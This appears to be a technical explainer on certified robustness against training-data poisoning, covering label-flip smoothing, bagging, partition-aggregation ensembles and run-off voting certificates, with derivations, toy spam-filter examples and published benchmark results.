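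Linear regression avoids the problem. The classifier fits a linear function to labels of 0 and 1 by least squares and predicts class 1 if the output is at least ½. For a given test input, this output is a weighted sum of the training labels, α<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>n</sub>*y*<sub>n</sub>, with weights

α = *X*(*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup> *h*(*x*)<sup>T</sup>.

Here *X* contains the features of the training examples, *h*(*x*) contains the features of the test input, and λ limits how large the fitted coefficients become. The labels don't appear in this expression, so retraining on new labels only means taking their sum with the same weights.

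The random labels ỹ<sub>i</sub> are independent, so a standard tool called the Chernoff bound limits the probability that their weighted sum falls on the losing side:

Pr[Σ α<sub>i</sub>ỹ<sub>i</sub> ≤ ½] ≤ min<sub>t>0</sub> e<sup>t/2</sup> Π E[e<sup>−tα<sub>i</sub>ỹ<sub>i</sub></sup>].

For any positive *t*, e<sup>t(½ − Σα<sub>i</sub>ỹ<sub>i</sub>)</sup> is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the sum is ½ or less. Its average is therefore at least the probability that the sum is ½ or less. Because the labels are flipped independently, this average is a product with one factor per training example, and each factor has only two terms, one for a flipped label and one for an unflipped label. A computer can quickly find the *t* that gives the smallest bound. One minus that bound is a guaranteed lower limit for *p*, and computing it requires no sampling.

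The proof treats the weights as fixed while the labels change. In their experiments, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ with a formula that includes the error of a linear fit to the training labels, which an attacker can influence. Strictly, the certificate requires a λ chosen without the labels under attack. The features must also be chosen without those labels, which is why they obtained them from other data or without using labels.

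The method was tested on five datasets. MNIST 1/7 contains only the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish. The table gives the certified accuracy for the noise level that did best at 100 flips.

| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | *q* | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 2 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| Full MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
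| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Dogfish | 2 | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8% | 59.8% | 53.9% |

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 50% on the two-class datasets, however many labels the attacker flips. The result for 100 flips on IMDB is barely better than that. Certified accuracy also depends heavily on the quality of the features. For MNIST 1/7, a neural network learned the features from the other eight digits, while for full MNIST the classifier used 30 statistical components of the images.

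On Dogfish, 23 flips were enough to change the undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of the test images, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. On MNIST 1/7, simple attacks with 500 flips cut the undefended network's accuracy from about 99% to 46.7%, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 74.7% at *q* = 0.3. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier on MNIST 1/7. Its accuracy under attack was less than ten percentage points above its certified accuracy, so the certificates there were not far below the true robustness.

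They suggest that the certificate also covers attacks that alter an image but not its label, since making an image unlike its label resembles changing the label. The proof doesn't support this, because altering an image changes *X*, which changes the weights that the proof holds fixed.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the classifier as one of its certified base models. Rose and Oprea obtain tight certificates for the same label noise with any learning algorithm, but they must train an ensemble to estimate the vote shares.

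### Drawing small subsamples

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which dates from 1996, is a common way to improve accuracy. It trains each base model on *k* examples drawn at random from the *n* training examples, with repeats allowed, and takes a majority vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2021) showed that this procedure already comes with a certificate, because the random choice of examples acts as the noise.

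The toy filter with draws of three reports was a small case of bagging, and the general derivation follows the same steps. Suppose the attacker replaces *r* of the *n* examples. Pick *k* positions at random and take the examples at those positions from both the clean and the poisoned dataset. A single pick misses all the replaced examples with probability 1 − *r*/*n*, and all *k* picks miss them with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>k</sup>. When they do, the two subsamples are identical and the base models vote the same way. The total variation distance is therefore at most 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>k</sup>, and the prediction stays the same if

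*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> > 2(1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>k</sup>).

For MNIST with *n* = 60,000, *k* = 100 and *r* = 100, a subsample contains at least one replaced example 15.4% of the time. The vote gap must therefore exceed about 31 percentage points. If 66% of the vote goes to one class and 34% to another, replacing any 100 training images cannot change the prediction, whatever the new images and labels are.

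The exact theorem of Jia and colleagues also allows the poisoned dataset to have a different size *n′*. It certifies *r* changes if

max<sub>n−r ≤ n′ ≤ n+r</sub> [ (*n′*/*n*)<sup>k</sup> − 2((max(*n*, *n′*) − *r*)/*n*)<sup>k</sup> + 1 ] < *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> − δ.

The rounding term δ is less than 2/*n*<sup>k</sup> and makes no practical difference. When the attacker only replaces examples, *n′* equals *n* and the theorem reduces to the simple condition. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives no stronger certificate than total variation here, because every subsample without a replaced example is equally likely under both datasets, and every other subsample can occur under only one of them. Rose and Oprea prove that in such cases the total variation distance determines the best possible certificate.

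For attacks that only delete or only insert examples, the theorem is an improvement. The table shows the vote gap needed to certify 100 changes with *n* = 60,000 and *k* = 100.

| Attack | Exact condition on the gap | Gap needed | Gap needed with total variation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | More than 2(1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>k</sup>) | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Deletion only | More than 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>k</sup> | 0.154 | 0.307 |
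| Insertion only | More than (1 + *r*/*n*)<sup>k</sup> − 1 | 0.181 | 0.307 |

Deletion is the easiest change to withstand. In the worst case, every subsample that contained a deleted example had voted for the leading class, so the leader loses 15.4 percentage points. The remaining subsamples all become more likely by the same factor, so the runner-up overtakes the leader only if the original gap was smaller than 15.4 points. The total variation argument instead assumes that the runner-up gains everything the leader loses. With insertion, the new subsamples can all vote for the runner-up, but the old ones keep the same proportions relative to one another.

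The theorem also covers attackers who mix replacements, insertions and deletions. Jia and colleagues count each of these as one change. In terms of the symmetric difference, a replacement is a deletion plus an insertion, so a radius of 100 permits up to 100 deletions and 100 insertions at the same time. Mixes with more replacements are harder to withstand, and in the MNIST example pure replacement is the worst case for every *r* up to 418. The certificate there stops at 414 even when all the models agree and the gap is 1, so the simple condition for replacements also gives the right radius for mixed attacks. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the results for replacement alone and for all attacks together coincide.

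Jia and colleagues prove that their radius is tight if nothing is known about the learning algorithm. For any larger number of changes, there is some algorithm with the same vote shares whose leading label would be tied or overtaken. A particular algorithm may be more robust. With draws of three, the toy filter's certificate covers two rewritten reports but not three, although "spam" would keep its majority even after four. The bound allows for a single rewritten report deciding the vote of every subsample that contains it, whereas in the toy filter the other two reports in the draw can outvote it.

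The guarantee also treats each test input separately. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, instead calculate the largest number of predictions that one poisoned training set can change. They also replace the random draws with a fixed rule based on a hash function, which limits how many subsamples each poisoned example can appear in.

### What a larger radius costs

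More noise makes the clean and poisoned datasets harder to tell apart, so the same vote certifies more changes. In the formula for label flipping, a vote share of 0.99 certifies 19 flips at *q* = 0.4 and 322 at *q* = 0.475. But a model trained on labels that are almost random rarely wins 99% of the vote. The certified accuracy on MNIST 1/7 shows the result:

| *q* | 1 flip | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
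|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| 0.4 | 86.6% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| 0.475 | 72.9% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

The best noise level depends on how many flips the defender expects. If the defender expects only a few, heavy noise lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points to provide protection that isn't needed.

On harder tasks, more noise can reduce both accuracy and radius. Raising *q* from 0.012 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered the certified accuracy at every number of flips that Rosenfeld and colleagues reported, from 62.3% to 53.8% at 100 flips and from 12.0% to 2.1% at 400. They attribute this to how easily a few flips change the classifier's predictions. If the attacker's flips can change many votes, the defender's random flips can too, so the gap between the classes shrinks faster than the noise hides the attack.

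In bagging, the size of the subsamples controls the same trade-off. With 60,000 training examples and a vote of 90% to 10%, the simple condition certifies 1,013 replacements for subsamples of 30 examples, 305 for subsamples of 100 and 30 for subsamples of 1,000. The radius is roughly proportional to *n*/*k*. But a base model trained on only 30 of the 60,000 images makes more mistakes, so a vote of 90% to 10% is less common. Jia and colleagues found that larger subsamples gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

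CIFAR-10 images are harder to learn from than MNIST's handwritten digits, so Jia and colleagues used subsamples of 500 from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 30 for MNIST. At this size no prediction can have a radius above 69, even if every base model predicts the same label, because 70 replacements would put a poisoned example in more than half of the subsamples. Using features from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the trade-off considerably by making subsamples of 100 images workable, though here too the guarantee doesn't cover poison in ImageNet.

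The defender can also combine subsampling with noise. BagFlip draws subsamples and then randomly changes their features and labels, whereas RAB adds noise to the features of the full training set. The extra noise helps only if it hides the attacker's changes without hiding what the models need to learn. In Rose and Oprea's experiments, adding label noise to bagging improved the certificates on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on the ten-class originals. They explain that an image still contains plenty of information after some noise, while the label is the model's only information about what the image shows. They recommend plain bagging if the attacker can change the features by a large amount, because noise strong enough to hide such a change would make the images unrecognisable.

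## Why does a majority vote over separately trained models resist poisoning?

When the training set is split into separate shards, each example reaches exactly one base model, so one insertion or deletion can change at most one vote. The defender can also count the votes exactly. In bagging, one poisoned example can enter any number of random subsamples, and the defender has to estimate the vote from a limited number of trained models.

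Levine and Feizi named this method Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). Suppose the toy spam filter sorts its 50 reports into ten shards by the last digit of the reporter's account number. Each shard votes for its more common report, and the filter follows the majority. Ties at either stage count as spam. If eight shards vote "spam" and two vote "not spam", a spammer who files three fake reports can change at most three votes. The worst result is a 5–5 tie, so the "prize" message still goes to the spam folder.

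### Building the shards

For a larger dataset and *k* shards, the method has four steps.

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by *k* and use the remainder to choose the shard.
3. Train one base model on each shard, using nothing from the other shards.
4. For each test input, count the base models' predictions and return the most common class. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

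The hash must not depend on an example's position in the dataset. Suppose the toy filter put the first five reports in the first shard, the next five in the second, and so on. Inserting one fake report at the front would then push a report from each shard into the next, changing all ten shards and possibly all ten votes. When the hash depends only on content, every existing report stays in its shard. For the same reason, the hash must not depend on the total number of examples.

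An attacker who knows the hash function can change a few pixels to send a poisoned image to a shard of their choice, but each image still goes into only one shard.

Training must also produce the same model from the same shard every time, or votes could change without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each shard because models trained with the same seed tended to make the same mistakes. They also corrected existing training code that normalised the images with constants computed from the whole training set, since one poisoned image could have affected every base model through those constants.

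### The certified radius

Let *n*<sub>c</sub> be the number of votes for the winning class *c*, and *n*<sub>c′</sub> the number for a rival *c′*. The proof has three steps.

1. If the attacker makes *r* insertions or deletions, at most *r* shards change. The other shards produce the same models as before, and therefore the same votes.
2. In the worst case, every affected model used to vote for *c* and now votes for *c′*. This leaves *c* with *n*<sub>c</sub> − *r* votes and gives *c′* a total of *n*<sub>c′</sub> + *r*.
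3. The prediction stays the same if *n*<sub>c</sub> − *r* ≥ *n*<sub>c′</sub> + *r* + 1[*c′* < *c*]. The last term is 1 if a tie between the two classes goes to *c′*, and 0 if it goes to *c*.

Solving for *r* and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

radius = ⌊ (*n*<sub>c</sub> − max<sub>c′≠c</sub> (*n*<sub>c′</sub> + 1[*c′* < *c*])) / 2 ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 250 shards produce 150 votes for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and 40 for other classes. After 45 changes, the two leading classes could have 105 votes each. The radius is therefore 45 if a tie goes to the winner and 44 if it goes to the runner-up. This calculation does not use the 40 other votes, although a run-off election can.

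The radius can never exceed *k*/2, so certifying large attacks requires many shards. Each base model then has little training data and is less accurate, but voting recovers much of the lost accuracy. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, each base model learned from about 50 images and had an average accuracy of 77%, while the majority vote was 95.85% accurate.

Using fixed shards instead of random subsamples requires only a slightly larger vote gap for a certificate. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods when each base model gets 50 of MNIST's 60,000 labels and an attacker has flipped 200. A random subset contains at least one flipped label 15.4% of the time, while the flipped labels can fall in at most 16.7% of 1,200 separate shards. The required gap therefore rises from 30.8 to 33.3 percentage points, and the defender no longer has to allow for sampling error.

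### When the attacker can change only labels

In DPA, a radius of 45 covers only 22 label flips, because a relabelled example may move to a different shard and change two votes. Levine and Feizi's variant for label flipping, semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), assigns examples to shards without using their labels. A relabelled example therefore stays in its shard and changes at most one vote, so the same 150-to-60 vote certifies 45 flips.

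SS-DPA sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the shards in turn. Using an image's position this way is safe because this attacker can't add, remove or alter images. The shards are more even than with hashing, which helps the base models. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, the number of label flips certified for at least half of the test images rose from 460 to 485.

The larger benefit is that every base model can learn from all the images, as long as it sees only the labels in its own shard. A neural network first learns features from all the training images without their labels. Each base model then learns to classify images from those features, using the labels in its shard. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the base models had an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 23.2% in DPA. However, the guarantee fails if the attacker can alter even one image, because that could change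 the features that all the models share.

Levine and Feizi applied this idea to MNIST 1/7 with the smallest possible shards, one label each, which gave 13,007 base models. A clustering algorithm first divided the images into two groups without using any labels. Each base model then applied its one label to the whole group containing its training image, and the other label to the other group. The majority vote classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and each of these predictions had a radius of 5,952 flips, almost 46% of the training labels. That radius corresponds to a vote of 12,456 to 551. The method works here because images of 1s and 7s form two distinct groups even without labels, which is unusual.

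### Letting base models share examples

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained larger radii by giving each example to several base models, although it may seem that each example should reach as few as possible. Their method, Finite Aggregation, splits the training set by hash into *kd* small parts and trains *kd* base models. A fixed rule sends each part to *d* models, and each model receives *d* parts. Each model therefore still learns from about 1/*k* of the data, as it would in DPA with *k* shards.

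One poisoned example now affects *d* votes instead of one, but there are *d* times as many votes. The gain comes from knowing which models share each part. If those models already disagree about a test input, some of them aren't voting for the leading class, so the attacker can't take *d* votes away from it with one change.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, six DPA models cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One change can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, tying the two classes at two votes each. Finite Aggregation with *d* = 2 has twelve models, and the same proportions give six votes for "cat" and two for each of the others. If no two models that share a part both vote "cat", one change can remove only one "cat" vote and add at most two "dog" votes, so "cat" still wins, at worst by five to four.

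The general certificate assigns a cost to each part. For a given rival *c′*, a model that votes for the leader *c* contributes 2 to the cost, because switching its vote to *c′* narrows the gap by two. A model that votes for a third class contributes 1, and a model that already votes for *c′* contributes 0. Let *w*<sub>j</sub> be the total for the *d* models that use part *j*, and let *N*<sub>c</sub> and *N*<sub>c′</sub> be the vote counts among all *kd* models. The prediction is safe against *r* insertions or deletions if, for every rival,

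(sum of the *r* largest *w*<sub>j</sub>) ≤ *N*<sub>c</sub> − *N*<sub>c′</sub> − 1[*c′* < *c*].

No *w*<sub>j</sub> can exceed 2*d*. Even if *w*<sub>j</sub> were 2*d* for every part, the condition would be no stricter than DPA's. Finite Aggregation therefore certifies at least as much as DPA when the classes have the same shares of the vote under both methods, and it can certify more when models that share data disagree.

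In the experiments, sharing data hardly affected the accuracy of the base models. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, their average accuracy was 56.15% for DPA and 56.27% for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 32. Certified accuracy at 10 insertions or deletions rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, but this required training 1,600 models instead of 50. Smaller values of *d* required fewer models but raised certified accuracy less, and in a few cases it was slightly below DPA's.

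Training models on overlapping data does not by itself improve a certificate. Chen and colleagues created overlapping training sets by splitting the whole dataset several times, using a different hash each time. The certified results were best with one split, which is the same as DPA. Their certificate assumes a poisoned example could land in the most damaging shard of every split at once, whereas Finite Aggregation assigns each part of the data to a fixed set of models.

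### How many predictions can one attack change?

Certified accuracy allows a different attack on each test input, so it can overstate the damage from any one attack. The collective certificates of Chen and colleagues correct for this by counting only the predictions that a single choice of poisoned shards can change.

Suppose three base models classify three messages as follows.

| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
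|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spam | Spam | Not spam |
| B | Not spam | Spam | Spam |
| C | Spam | Not spam | Spam |

The majority labels all three messages as spam. Poisoning one shard can reverse any one of these verdicts, so each has a certified radius of zero. But it cannot reverse all three, because each model already votes "not spam" on one message, and changing that vote would only add to the majority for spam. Poisoning the first shard, for example, can change the verdicts on A and C but not on B. A collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the three verdicts survives when one shard is poisoned.

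For DPA, let *A*<sub>g</sub> be 1 if the attacker changes shard *g* and 0 otherwise. The calculation chooses these values to

maximise the number of changed predictions, subject to *A*<sub>1</sub> + … + *A*<sub>k</sub> ≤ *r*.

Here *r* counts insertions and deletions. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For larger tasks, Chen and colleagues divide the test inputs into groups, solve the problem for each group and add up the results. This lets the attacker use a different attack on each group, so the total may overstate the damage but never understates it. With one input per group, the method gives the same result as pointwise certificates.

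On Electricity, a dataset with two classes, the collective certificate showed that one insertion or deletion could change at most 85 of 10,000 predictions by an ensemble of 20 models, whereas pointwise certificates left 142 unprotected. On CIFAR-10, with 50 shards and five insertions or deletions, the collective certificate raised the number of test images guaranteed to stay correctly classified from 5,864 to 6,147 out of 10,000.

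These figures apply only to the test inputs included in the calculation and, like a bound on average error, don't show which predictions will survive. Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "certified fraction" for the share of inputs with pointwise certificates and "certified accuracy" only for the collective figure.

### The worst case for a poisoned shard

All these certificates assume that an attacker who changes one example in a shard can make the base model trained on that shard predict anything. This assumption makes the proof valid for any deterministic learning algorithm and any poisoned example, but it can make the certified radius much smaller than the true one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) keeps the assumption when extending the method to generated text.

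In the toy filter with ten shards, suppose six of the eight shards voting "spam" each contain three "spam" reports and two "not spam" reports, and the other two each contain four "spam" and one "not spam". The two shards voting "not spam" each contain two "spam" and three "not spam". The DPA certificate covers three changes, but the true radius is seven. Because ties count as spam, the spammer has to reverse four "spam" shards, and reversing each one takes at least two insertions or deletions, for a total of eight changes. The original filter can withstand ten changes, so splitting the reports also weakened the filter itself.

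*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* computes or bounds, for each base model and each class, the smallest number of label flips that would make the model predict that class. It then finds the fewest flips that would change the majority vote. Suppose eight of ten models vote for the leading class, the other two vote for one rival, ties go to the leader, and each of the eight models needs 40 flips to switch to that rival. The attacker must switch four of them, which takes 160 flips, so the certified radius is 159. The standard certificate gives 3 because it assumes the worst case, in which one flip is enough to switch a model.

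On CIFAR-10 with only ten shards, this calculation gave a median radius of 219 flips for correctly classified images, while the standard certificate cannot exceed 5. With 1,000 shards, the median fell to 173. The gap between the two certificates narrowed as the number of shards grew, because a single flip could then actually change a base model's prediction. Single models trained on the full dataset also had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same type of model, so splitting the data may reduce robustness that a model already has.

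This evidence covers only label flipping, and the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. The comparison also depends on the base model. Levine and Feizi certified 392 flips on CIFAR-10 using 1,000 shards and a different kind of model, well above the 219 reported for ten shards.

Splitting the data may be close to the best possible defence against attackers who can insert and delete any examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate at most a constant multiple of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. DPA with *n* examples per shard has *N*/*n* votes and a radius of up to half that number. If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on DPA with the most data-efficient base model by more than a constant factor, though that factor could be large in practice.

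## What does a run-off election add to the majority vote?

A majority vote uses only each base model's top-ranked class. But most classifiers score every class and predict the one with the highest score, so the scores also show each model's second-ranked class. In the earlier vote of 150 to 60 to 40, the last 40 models all vote for a third class. The majority-vote certificate ignores those 40 models, even if all of them score the winner above the runner-up.

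Run-Off Election, a method by Rezaei and colleagues, uses these preferences. It takes the base models from Deep Partition Aggregation or Finite Aggregation and counts their votes in two rounds.

1. Each model votes for its highest-scoring class. The two classes with the most votes become the finalists.
2. Every model votes again, this time for whichever finalist it scores higher. The class with more votes is the prediction.

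A fixed order of the classes settles ties in both rounds.

Rezaei and colleagues accept that when a model chose neither finalist, its scores for the two may be less reliable than its first choice. But they point out that choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among all of them, and that the extra votes make the attacker's task harder.

To illustrate the difference, suppose nine base models rank three classes as follows, and ties go to the class that comes first alphabetically.

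| Number of models | First choice | Choice between A and B | Choice between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | A |
| 2 | C | A | C |

The majority vote elects A by 4 votes to 3. If one poisoned example switches a model from A to B, then B wins by 4 to 3, so the certified radius is zero. In the run-off, A and B reach the second round and the two models that chose C support A, so A wins by 6 to 3. The same attack leaves A ahead by 5 to 4.

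This doesn't yet prove that A is safe against one change, because a run-off gives the attacker more options than a majority vote. For example, the attacker can take votes away from B in round one so that A faces C instead.

### Three ways to lose

With disjoint shards, one insertion or deletion affects one base model. In the worst case it changes all of that model's scores, and therefore its votes in both rounds. For two classes *c* and *c′* with *N*<sub>c</sub> and *N*<sub>c′</sub> votes, Rezaei and colleagues define

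gap(*c*, *c′*) = *N*<sub>c</sub> − *N*<sub>c′</sub> + 1[a tie goes to *c*].

Class *c* is ahead as long as the gap is above zero. As in a majority vote, one change can lower the gap by at most two, so the number of changes needed to put *c′* ahead is at least half the gap, rounded up. If *c′* is already ahead, that number is zero.

The most direct attack makes the winner lose round two to its original opponent. In the example, the gap between A and B in that round is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so this takes two changes.

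The attacker can also put a different class into the run-off against the winner. That class must overtake the other finalist in round one and then beat the winner in round two. Both must happen, so the attack takes at least as many changes as the harder of the two would take alone. In the example, C trails B by 2 votes to 3, so one change is enough to overtake it. But A beats C by 7 to 2 in a direct contest, so C needs at least three changes to win.

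The attacker's remaining option is to keep the winner out of round two, which requires two rivals to overtake it in round one. This is harder to calculate because moving a vote from the winner to one rival reduces the winner's lead over that rival by two votes, but its lead over the other by only one. The attacker therefore has to decide how to divide the changes between the rivals.

Rezaei and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer for large gaps from the answers for smaller ones. Let *T*(*i*, *j*) be the smallest number of changes that can bring gaps of *i* and *j* down to zero or below. If both gaps are at least 2,

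*T*(*i*, *j*) = 1 + min{ *T*(*i* − 2, *j* − 1), *T*(*i* − 1, *j* − 2) }.

The 1 stands for the next change, and the two terms in brackets are the numbers of changes still needed if the changed vote goes to the first rival or to the second. If either gap is 0 or 1, *T*(*i*, *j*) is half the larger gap, rounded up, because the changes that close the larger gap also close the smaller one.

In the example, the round-one gaps are 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 between A and B and 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 between A and C. The formula gives

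*T*(2, 3) = 1 + min{ *T*(0, 2), *T*(1, 1) } = 1 + 1 = 2.

Every entry in this table equals the largest of *i*/2, *j*/2 and (*i* + *j*)/3, each rounded up. The third term appears because one change lowers the sum of the two gaps by at most three.

### The certificate

An attacker can choose any of these routes and any rivals, so the certificate has to allow for the cheapest combination. Write *w* for the winner and *s* for the other finalist. Let gap<sub>1</sub> be the gap in round one and gap<sub>2</sub> the gap when every model chooses between just two classes. Changing the prediction takes at least the smaller of these two numbers:

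- min *T*(gap<sub>1</sub>(*w*, *c*), gap<sub>1</sub>(*w*, *c′*)), over all pairs of rivals *c* and *c′*
- min max{ ⌈gap<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *c*)/2⌉, ⌈gap<sub>2</sub>(*w*, *c*)/2⌉ }, over all rivals *c*

Negative gaps count as zero. The second line also covers the original opponent, *s*. When *c* is *s*, the first term is zero because *s* has already reached the final. The certified radius is one less than the smaller number.

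For the nine models, the three routes require at least two, three and two changes respectively. The attacker therefore needs at least two changes, so the run-off certifies a radius of one, where the majority vote certified zero.

The attacker can defeat the run-off by changing only two votes, one from A to B and another from A to C. Round one then has 2 votes for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so A is eliminated.

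In a second attack, the attacker poisons the two models that chose C so that they still rank C first but now prefer B to A. A, B and C again get 4, 3 and 2 votes in round one, but B wins round two by 5 to 4. A majority vote would still have elected A, because it counts only first choices, which this attack doesn't change.

### When the base models share data

The same reasoning applies to Finite Aggregation, except that one insertion or deletion can change *d* votes in each round. To find how many changes would let *c′* overtake *c*, Rezaei and colleagues weight each part of the data as the majority-vote certificate does. Each of the part's models adds 2 if it votes for *c*, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it votes for *c′*. They then find the smallest number of parts whose weights can add up to at least the gap. In round two there are no third classes, so each model adds either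 2 or 0.

The dynamic programme doesn't carry over to this setting, because one change can now affect several models that vote differently. To bound the cost of eliminating the winner, Rezaei and colleagues calculate three numbers instead and use the largest:

- the changes needed for the first rival to overtake the winner
- the changes needed for the second rival to overtake the winner
- the changes needed to bring the sum of the two gaps down to zero

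The third number is a valid limit because two gaps that are both zero or negative can't have a positive sum. In this calculation, each model adds 3 to a part's weight if it votes for the winner, 0 if it votes for either rival, and 1 if it votes for any other class. When *d* = 1, the first, second and third numbers match *i*/2, *j*/2 and (*i* + *j*)/3.

Suppose a part reaches two models, one that votes for A and one that votes for C but prefers A to B. The part's weight is 2 + 1 = 3 if the attacker tries to make B overtake A in round one, and 2 + 2 = 4 if the attacker tries to make B beat A in round two. If the attacker tries to eliminate A by using B and C together, the part's weight in the sum is 3 + 0 = 3.

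If a model is trained on two poisoned parts, the calculation counts it twice, although the attacker can change its vote only once. The certificate is still valid but may be smaller than necessary.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a variant with disjoint shards, training *d* models on each shard from different random seeds and averaging the models' scores. One insertion or deletion still affects only one shard, so the original certificate applies unchanged.

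### When the run-off helps little

With two classes, a run-off is the same as a majority vote, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) note in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*. Every model has already voted for one of the only two candidates, so a second round would add nothing to the toy spam filter.

With more than two classes, the effect depends on the models that chose neither finalist. Each of these adds one vote to the winner's lead if it ranks the winner above the other finalist, and subtracts one if it ranks the winner below. In the vote of 150 to 60 to 40, suppose that ties go to the winner and that the runner-up's 60 models all rank the winner above the third class. The certified radius then depends on how many of the remaining 40 models rank the winner above the runner-up.

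| How the 40 models vote in round two | Result of round two | Run-off radius | Majority-vote radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for the winner | 190 to 60 | 65 | 45 |
| Half for each finalist | 170 to 80 | 45 | 45 |
| All for the runner-up | 150 to 100 | 25 | 45 |

If the winner already has nearly all the votes, few models are left to add to its lead in the run-off. With votes split 240, 6 and 4, the majority vote certifies 117 changes and the run-off at most 119.

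A close three-way contest also limits the benefit. Suppose 100 models split 34, 33 and 33 between classes A, B and C, and every model that voted for B or C ranks A second. A would win round two by 67 to 33, but the certified radius is only one, because two changes that move one vote from A to each rival would eliminate A in round one.

### When it certifies less

The last row of the table shows that the run-off can certify less than the majority vote for the same prediction. This also happens in a smaller case, where nine models vote 5, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, and C's voters prefer B to A. The majority vote certifies one change, since A would still lead by 4 to 3. In the run-off, A beats B by only 5 to 4, so switching one model from A to B reverses the result.

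In other cases the run-off is as robust as the majority vote, but its certificate is too cautious. Suppose 13 models cast 8 votes for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. The models that vote for B rank C above A, and the one that votes for C ranks A above B. The majority vote certifies two changes. In the run-off, C needs two changes to overtake B in round one and two to beat A in round two. The formula allows for the same two changes doing both, so it certifies only one change.

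No such attack exists, because beating A in the direct contest requires switching two models that voted for A, which brings C to only 3 votes in round one, behind B's 4. The formula assumes that the same two changes can achieve both aims, but the attacker needs a third. The certificate is therefore sound but not complete, even if an attacker can make a poisoned model predict anything.

A run-off can also change the prediction, which can correct a mistake or introduce one. If the two C voters in the first nine-model example preferred B to A, B would win the run-off by 5 to 4 although A came first in round one.

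Rezaei and colleagues found small losses of this kind in practice. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, the run-off lowered certified accuracy at five insertions or deletions from 46.16% to 46.09% with 100 base models, but raised it for larger attacks. They attribute such losses to the run-off being slightly less accurate without an attack, because it also counts the votes of models that are wrong about a particular image.

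A run-off can also raise accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd used run-offs in a related defence that gives each base model all the training examples but only some of their features, such as a few pixels of each image. On MNIST, with 240 models that each saw three or four of the 784 pixels, switching from a majority vote to a run-off raised accuracy from 28.13% to 48.33%. On CIFAR-10, with 115 models, the same switch barely changed accuracy, from 62.39% to 62.35%. Models that see so little often get their first choice wrong, but the MNIST result suggests that their lower rankings can still contain useful information.

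### What the second round costs

The run-off requires no extra training. A defender who already has the base models for a majority vote can switch to a run-off by changing how the votes are counted, as long as the models provide scores as well as a predicted class.

The run-off certificate takes slightly more computation than the majority-vote certificate. For *k* disjoint shards, the dynamic programme fills a table with (*k* + 2)² entries, or 63,504 for 250 models. The table depends only on the sizes of the gaps, so Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate it once and reuse it for every test input. With ten classes, each input then needs checks on 36 pairs of rivals for round one and nine possible opponents for round two. These checks are simple arithmetic on vote counts and take very little time compared with training the models.

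Rezaei and colleagues suggest that run-offs could also work with randomly drawn training sets, as in bagging, or with more than two rounds. They leave open how to calculate a certificate for random training sets. More rounds would make the certificate harder to derive and would rely even more on the models' lower-ranked scores, which could reduce accuracy.

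## How does abstract interpretation bound every possible training run?

Abstract interpretation runs the learning algorithm once on a compact description of all the training sets an attacker could have produced. The result covers every model that training on those sets could produce, so a prediction is certified if all these models make it. The defender still deploys one ordinary model, without voting or added noise.

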